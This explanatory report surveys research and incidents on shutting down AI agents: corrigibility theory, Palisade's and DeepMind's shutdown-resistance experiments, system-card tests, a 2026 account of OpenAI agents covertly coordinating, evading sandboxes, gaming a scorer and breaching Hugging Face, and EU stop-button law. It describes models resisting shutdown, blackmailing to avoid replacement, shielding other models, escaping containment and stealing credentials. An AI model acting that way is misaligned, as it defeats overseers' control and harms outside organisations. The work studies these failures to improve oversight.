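After training, the probability that the model would accept a worse result to influence its shutdown fell well below one half in both models, so the training did more than make the answers random. But the theory requires that an agent never make this choice, and Qwen still made it with a probability of 0.30. Llama also overgeneralized. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, it became reluctant to influence its shutdown even where doing so had no downside or improved the result for every length of run. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the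 training reduced the rate at which the model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the labelled options. No model carried out a long task with tools, and nobody tried to switch one off. The results show that the training can carry over from one kind of question to another, but not that an agent would leave its stop button alone in the middle of a task.

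Under Thornley's proposal, a neutral agent may still start other agents that are not neutral, a gap that *Corrigibility* also identified. According to a reply posted below *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the proposal does not guarantee against this, but the easiest agent to create is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. The reply adds that people would probably notice, because a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. The argument about copies is less reassuring for today's agents, which can start another company's model with a single tool call.

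Neutrality also makes an agent less useful in ordinary work. A fully neutral agent running on a laptop would make no effort to get the charger plugged in before the battery died. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one, since an agent that collected as many coins as possible would have to prefer longer runs, and that preference might lead it to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful. How much usefulness they lose depends on how often a task requires the agent to keep itself running, and collecting coins in a maze is a poor guide to that.

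### Which assumptions fail for a language model

Most of these theories begin with a goal written as a formula. Developers instead train a language model first to predict text and then on feedback about many kinds of answers and tasks, so it has no single utility function to which an engineer could add Armstrong's correction. It also may not act as if it had one. Some formal arguments show that agents with most possible goals would avoid shutdown, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most variants of an agent's goal is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. Training selects some goals over others, and it can include respect for requests to stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises this possibility as an objection to Thornley's theorem about shutdown.

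An agent with no lasting goal can still resist shutdown during a single task if it has a strong tendency to complete that task. If a user asks it to finish a job and training has rewarded finished jobs, the model may produce tool calls that keep the job going, including calls that get around a shutdown.

Safe interruptibility assumes an agent that learns while it works. In most agents today, the model's parameters stay fixed during a task, so stopping it mid-task teaches it nothing. The problem returns if the developer later trains the model on recorded runs, because interrupted runs tend to earn less reward. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing those runs can also introduce a bias. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make the actions that earned more reward more likely, rather than with Q-learning's table of values. Cullen and colleagues also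 used a policy-gradient method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists such methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible in their basic form, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. A guarantee that requires endless visits to every possible situation also does not apply to language models, because no model will visit them all even once.

The off-switch game assumes an agent that bases its decisions on probabilities about what the human values. A language model can write "I am 90% sure" and then make a tool call inconsistent with that statement. Developers can train it to ask when it is uncertain, but the asking then comes from the training, and the proof that deferring benefits the agent does not guarantee that behavior.

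Thornley's condition transfers most easily, because it defines preferences by choices, regardless of what causes them. But the choices must be stable. If a model avoids giving something up to delay a shutdown in a multiple-choice question but tries to delay one when the same situation comes up in a log file, its answers do not show that it is neutral.

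## Experiments on whether language models allow a shutdown

Palisade Research, a US organisation that studies AI safety, tested what language models do when a shutdown interrupts their task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Some models prevented the shutdown and carried on with the task.

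### Palisade's experiment

The model worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which it could run commands. It had to run a command to get each of a short series of simple arithmetic problems, solve them, and submit all the answers at the end. After a few problems, a message warned that the next request would shut down the machine. If the model made the request anyway, the machine shut down and the task stayed unfinished. The researchers counted a run as shutdown resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and continued the task.

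The researchers varied what they wrote about shutdown in the prompt, how forcefully they worded it, and whether they put the instruction in the user's message or the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take priority over the user's.

The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it, according to Thorstad. He does not find this surprising, since the prompt asked them to finish a task and gave no reason to accept an interruption. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with two figures from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

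| What the prompt told Grok 4 | Runs with resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 93% |
| Allow it (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% |

The 97% rate has a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 98%, which is narrow because Palisade ran the same test about a thousand times. The interval covers only chance variation between those runs, and a different task could produce a very different rate.

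Many of the other models rarely resisted shutdown. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That conclusion is fair when the instruction to allow shutdown is in the user's message. But Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where even o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted in 23% of runs.

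Schlatter and colleagues call it surprising that the instruction to allow shutdown worked less well with these models in the system prompt than in the user's message. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that the task was also in the user's message, so an instruction there qualified it more directly. The effect matters in practice because, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, a developer who discovers shutdown resistance would naturally put the duty to allow shutdown into the system prompt.

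### Google DeepMind's explanation

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to follow two conflicting instructions. The user had asked for the answers to all the problems, but a shutdown made it impossible to submit them. The researchers' paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

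| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if it receives a shutdown message | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as a failure unless Gemini immediately requested the next problem, so even an attempt to submit the answers early counted as one. The 7% pass rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful interference with the shutdown.

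The researchers also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it had also written that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Written reasoning can be incomplete, but this explanation fits the results, because the resistance disappeared when the researchers removed the conflict.

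The third version gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep requesting problems after the warning, because Gemini had sometimes stopped making tool calls, apparently to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model how to comply. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

The researchers do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, or that they have ruled out a mild tendency towards self-preservation. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. They see the behaviour as a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions, not as evidence that a model is pursuing its own aims.

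### What the two groups disagree about

Palisade answered that clearer instructions lowered the rate of shutdown resistance but did not always bring it to zero. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, which relays a Guardian report on Palisade's update, Grok 4 and o3 still resisted under clarified instructions. Resistance was more common when models were told in the prompt that they would never run again.

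Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own test and found them less effective than their own prompts. A small replication supports Google DeepMind's wording. In a one-week project published on the blog of BlueDot, which organises training projects in AI safety, a participant ran Palisade's software with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's system prompt and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's wording. The absence of resistance with Google DeepMind's wording therefore does not depend on its test environment or stricter scoring, though the true rate of resistance could still be around 3%, given only 100 runs.

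Palisade's and Google DeepMind's measurements conflict less than the headlines did. Both groups found that a change of wording can move the rate of resistance from very high to nearly zero. Google DeepMind tested its wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but not on Grok 4, the model that resisted most. The two groups also got different results when they told models that the shutdown would be final, but Google DeepMind's prompt had already given shutdown priority, and Palisade's may have left more room for the threat to affect the models' behavior.

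In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, people disagree about what the behaviour means. One commenter argues that the models behaved as the old theories predict, avoiding a shutdown because it would have kept them from finishing the problems. An explicit instruction can override this tendency in one case, but developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance, and the tendency may grow as they train models on longer tasks.

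Another participant replies that resisting a shutdown to finish the task in the prompt is different from resisting it in every context. If a developer can write "shutdown always comes first" and the model obeys, the problem is much easier to manage than if training had given the model a lasting goal. The first commenter does not find this distinction very reassuring, because a model that worked out anew in each session that staying on was useful would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal.

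The commenters and researchers also disagree about how ambiguous the instructions were. A third commenter compares the test to a maths quiz, where it would be odd to hide your pen after the examiner has said that somebody may come to take it and that you should let them. One of the researchers compares the test to an escape room, where players who hear that taking a key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

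If ambiguity is the cause, the remedy is simple, but somebody has to foresee the conflict and add a rule about shutdown before the agent starts. Ordinary users will not usually do this. A developer can add the rule for all users, but would normally put it in the system prompt, where Palisade's instructions worked less well. A shutdown mechanism that works whether or not the model obeys avoids the problem.

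### Other shutdown experiments

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a robot dog controlled by a language model. In 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the model saw a person press the dog's shutdown button and acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a study in which all seven models tested sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down, though nobody had asked them to. Dawn Song, who led the research, says her team does not know why.

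*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether models judge a proposed replacement consistently, which is a milder effect. Most models were inconsistent, and the bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. The rate of inconsistent judgements was 3.5% for a Claude Sonnet model, the lowest in the test, and around 40% to 50% for some other capable models. These figures describe judgements, so they cannot be compared with Palisade's rates of interference.

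### From arithmetic problems to catastrophe

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction often meet the objection that somebody could simply shut a dangerous system down. Experiments like Palisade's seem to answer it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines how much they support that answer by separating three claims:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
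2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Thorstad expects little opposition to the first two claims and accepts that Palisade's study gives them some support. The argument about extinction needs the third claim, and he gives four reasons why the study is not enough to establish it: no model in the study would have done significant harm by continuing, the study used only one task, most of the resistance came from one model, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated it.

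The first two reasons are the strongest. A model that carries on with arithmetic after a shutdown warning may still stop when a person says that lives are at risk. The third is weaker once the results for system prompts are included. Google DeepMind's results cannot show that explaining the reason for a shutdown helps, though Thorstad takes them as a sign that it does. The models complied when told that a better model would replace them, but those prompts also gave shutdown priority, and compliance was already 100% without the explanation.

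Thorstad thinks theoretical arguments don't show that resistance to shutdown would lead to catastrophe either. According to a theorem by Thornley, an agent reliably prevents its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on. Thorstad replies that a request can change what the agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game. To predict catastrophe from the theorem, one has to assume that the agent gives little weight to what people want, or badly misjudges it, even after an emphatic warning.

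Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved another theorem, about situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. Many of those sets favour staying on in a new situation, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown there. Thorstad objects that models generalise from similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. It could likewise learn from some shutdown requests how to treat others.

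This shows which assumptions still need support, but not that catastrophic resistance is unlikely. Experiments could test some of these assumptions, for instance by comparing how often models comply when the request comes with a serious reason and when it doesn't. A failed shutdown can also be harmful even when nobody's survival is at stake. An agent that keeps issuing refunds for ten minutes after somebody tries to stop it does damage whether or not the third claim is true.

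### Newer models

Palisade's highest rates come from models released in 2025. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven newer models with a different method. They took records of agents at work, cut them off at various points, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what each model produced next.

The records came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers ran 63,000 tests, combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with six wordings of the request, ten positions and seven models.

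In many shutdown tests, an agent receives a sudden order to stop and cannot tell whether it comes from the person in charge or from an attacker, whom a well-trained model should ignore. In the main tests, the agent could therefore ask the harness to check the request's digital signature. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

The researchers had earlier run a smaller series without the signature check. They also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task, which it was supposed to ignore. The table gives the rate at which each model failed to comply with genuine requests, with and without the check, and the number of hidden requests that stopped it.

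| Model | SWE-bench, check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
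| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that rarely fails to comply with genuine shutdown requests may also comply with ones it should ignore. Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when the right person asked, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all of the hidden requests, but on Terminal-Bench it also failed to comply with almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, both models complied with nearly all genuine requests. The signature may not explain the whole improvement, because in the version with the check, agents were also told whom to trust and reminded how to verify the request.

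Some agents verified a request to stop but kept working, which accounts for 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Agents often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that the token budget was almost used up and told to stop immediately, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of the task. On Terminal-Bench, where many agents called the request suspicious, the failure rate peaked around the middle.

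In about 18% of the failures on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the option for postponing. Most failures on the two benchmarks were silent, meaning that the model just produced the next command for its task. Software that looked only for an explicit refusal would have missed them.

These rates are far below Palisade's, but the two experiments measure different things. Palisade let the model tamper with a shutdown mechanism in its computer environment. Biyani and colleagues only sent the model a message and scored its reply, so there was no mechanism to tamper with. They point out that a model could get a perfect score in their test and still manipulate its operator into never asking it to stop. Grok 4.6 complied with nearly every verified request, but that does not show how it would do in the test that Grok 4 failed.

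The older rates are therefore still good evidence that capable models can resist a shutdown to finish a trivial task, and that small changes in wording matter, but they are not good estimates for current models. The newer figures better indicate how current models respond to a stop message during software work, though they do not cover other kinds of work.

### What developers report

Some system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model, include results related to shutdown. According to Futurism, OpenAI reported a test by Apollo Research in which its o1 model tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism 5% of the time when it was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described a test set in a fictional office, where the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair.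 Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair about 84% of the time, according to News Ghana.

Rates like these depend heavily on the scenario. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that such behaviour in earlier tests came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language, which companies hardly ever use in their own prompts. Song says her team's prompts did not contain such language either, so it cannot explain why models protected each other.

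For its newest models, OpenAI emphasises measures other than shutdown resistance. The safety overview in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no rate for shutdown resistance. The card reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Staying within an authorised target is related to accepting a shutdown, since both require a model to leave a task unfinished, but a model could do one and not the other.

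Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and Biyani and colleagues found that their benchmark tests were easy to recognise. Two other models, used as judges, estimated the probability that a benchmark transcript came from an evaluation at 95% or higher on average. Their average estimate for the developers' sessions was 79%, close to the 81% for a reference set of transcripts from real use.

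A model might also underperform in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This limits how much confidence a rate of 0% can justify, though it is not evidence that Astra has sandbagged.

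## OpenAI's decisions to stop its agents, June to October 2026

Experiments on shutdown begin after someone has decided to stop a model, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's staff had to make that decision about running agents whose activity they only partly understood. Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, staff had investigated suspicious activity in the tests and allowed the tests to continue. Less than a week before the attack, they halted the tests but restarted them two days later.

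The main account of these decisions is a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, but they did not investigate OpenAI's response. What is known about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But many of OpenAI's research runs fetched software packages from the same internal service, and agents had been using that service to post messages to one another since May.

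### The alert of June 27

On June 27, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, since responders did not find the evidence until July 5. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the alert looked like part of the test, since hacking was expected in an evaluation of hacking skills.

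The word "advised" also does not make clear who had the authority to decide. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the existing rules were not clear enough. Stopping would have meant losing the results of one evaluation and the computing time already spent on it, but OpenAI could have repeated the evaluation later. The responders already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with one another, which seems reason enough to stop the test.

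### The halt of July 5 and the restart of July 7

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use brought the package service down. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other changes, which showed that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept its stored data as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Because the service had already failed, taking it offline caused little further disruption.

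The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By then, staff had rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential from new runs and blocked the weaknesses they had found. They had also reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect.

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They approved a restart without this information, although the June 27 responders had identified the board and another team had seen an agent using it in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

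This makes it doubtful that stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had halted the evaluation for two days and restarted it knowing no more than before, the agents would probably have found each other again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym experiments. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, and by July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and caution that those agents were often unreliable.

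Nobody at OpenAI decided whether to stop the agents during the attack, because nobody there had noticed it. The company used software to check the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it has improved its detection of this kind of behaviour since the attack, when it already knew what to look for, so the estimate is a weaker guide to how quickly it would notice a different kind of attack.

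The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. METR and Redwood do not know why. Two batches that had started at different times cut off at the same point. The remaining agents continued the attack, and OpenAI's timeline shows them downloading Hugging Face's private source code shortly after midnight on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

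### The halt of July 19 and 20

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials connected with the package service. Staff did not yet link the alert to Hugging Face and had to investigate before linking it to ExploitGym. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator control of a group of connected computers used for research.

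OpenAI would again have lost some evaluation results by stopping the agents, but by now they were gaining more access with every hour of delay. The responders had difficulty finding out which runs to stop. OpenAI has since begun building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task.

On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board and blocked ExploitGym from starting. They also cut research workloads off from outside networks. The same day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI's report dates its first containment measures to July 20, although staff had begun stopping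 runs the evening before.

By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack and any models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down another saved version from the same family that was still in light use. OpenAI had taken ten days to find this last known copy.

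None of this reversed what the agents had done. OpenAI could rebuild its own cluster, and Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but the agents had already copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### Why a group of agents is harder to halt

Ending an agent's processes stops its run, but a group's work can continue, partly because agents share credentials. OpenAI had given many of its research runs the same credential for the package service, so revoking it affected every run that used it, including those that had done nothing wrong. Agents also shared credentials they had found. On July 10, one posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the message board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. Revoking OpenAI's own credentials did not revoke these.

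Agents that have stopped can also leave behind material that later agents use. On July 19, agents running a different model found a stored key left over from earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have been enough to prevent this, because staff also had to find and remove what those agents had stored.

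Dividing work among agents makes each one less important. METR and Redwood describe one agent that gave out about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on, so the others could have continued if that agent had been stopped. New batches of agents also joined on July 10 and 11. To halt the group, OpenAI had to block new runs as well as end the current ones.

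The agents used their own stop signals, including HOLD, VETO and STOP, with mixed results. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that an action against Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A different agent complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause. A message is a weak way to stop even a single agent. In a group, it can fail because one agent ignores it or another tells the rest to carry on.

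Behaviour learned in training was the hardest thing to remove. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the message board was in use. It used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and some agents earned rewards after getting around the limits of their tasks. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July, it erased the messages but did not change the model, and agents running that model soon found another way to leave notes.

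OpenAI later measured this unauthorised communication in one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Its overall rate stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The company believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training models to cooperate through an approved tool.

The agents also rarely gave up. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Yet the 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating and could have stopped without losing points, but they continued for days because they expected a stricter check than OpenAI used. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken, which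 could mean that people need to halt fewer agents.

### The pauses and what had to change before each restart

OpenAI had already paused internal use of a model designed to work on a single task for a long time. In a July post, OpenAI said that previous models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

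After the attack, the company halted much more of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first two of these halts, and press reports describe the third.

| Halt | What OpenAI stopped | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 to 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations | A rebuilt package service, no shared credential in new runs, and fixes for known weaknesses |
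| After the July attack | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | A separate decision on each workload, with stronger isolation where needed |
| Two weeks, announced on August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger security in research environments, and monitoring of more training and evaluation runs |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluations and tool use with the most capable models | No internet access during frontier training, fixes for newly found flaws, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

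Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause, while OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold. On August 18, a significant number of workloads involving Astra were also still on hold pending stronger safeguards. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved workloads to the new environments.

OpenAI also changed its response to serious alerts. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Applied to the alert at 12:03 on July 19, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before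 the agents read the stored secrets.

In September, with the new arrangements in place, a research model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Detection had improved greatly since July, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Staff may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, though that is only a guess.

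Sources disagree about when the pause began. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives September 2, while TechSpot gives September 20. OpenAI's post of October 23, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, supports the later date. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the post as saying that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. CNA's "September 2" may be "September 20" with the last digit missing.

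Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. It had kept a few connected services for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. It did not resume training the model that had contacted the chatbot. Instead, it planned a new run with more alignment work, which avoids carrying over whatever that model had learned.

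Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

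During the September pause, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

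OpenAI also changed its shutdown systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A fast mechanism would have helped in September, when the automatic shutdown failed, but it would have made little difference on July 19, because most of that delay came before anybody gave the order.

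Anthropic also halted some of its work that summer, after its agents had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's August pause instead applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Both companies began their longer pauses only after their agents had attacked outside organisations.

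### What halting cost

OpenAI writes that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only specific figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment work. In November, it cited its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as another example of slowing down to meet its safety standards.

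Stopping one evaluation in June would have been far less disruptive than carrying on, even if OpenAI had then spent weeks investigating the message board. But the staff who made that decision could foresee only the immediate disruption of a halt, because the harm from carrying on depended on an attack that had not yet happened.

Other organisations also suffered much of the harm from letting the agents continue. Hugging Face had to investigate the breach and secure its systems. Since beginning a wider review in July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer that considers only its own losses will tend to wait too long before halting its agents, because it alone bears the losses from halting them, while others share the damage from letting them run.

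### The missed warning signs

Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, and OpenAI does not deny it. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and so admitted that it had failed to respond when it had reason to.

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either its safety or its security procedures, and that nobody passed the early signs to the right people. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Those rules address the weakness in the July 7 restart, when the people in charge lacked information their colleagues had already found. But they depend on staff recognising a warning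 sign, which is difficult when a test is meant to make agents behave like attackers.

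## Laws and official guidance that require a way to stop AI systems

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its agents and when to restart them. The European Union has passed a law requiring some AI systems to come with a way to stop them, and a bill in the US Congress would let the government order a company to shut down a model.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to, among other things, monitor the system for anomalies, stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much, and decide to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

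Overseers must also be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state". Cutting the power would not be enough if that left the system dangerous. Article 14 does not define a safe state, and it is often unclear what would count as one for an agent. For example, if an employer's agent is sorting 50 job applications and emailing the rejections, and someone stops it after 30 emails, it may be enough that no more emails go out. But the employer may also have to tell the 30 applicants that their rejections are under review, which a stop button alone would not do.

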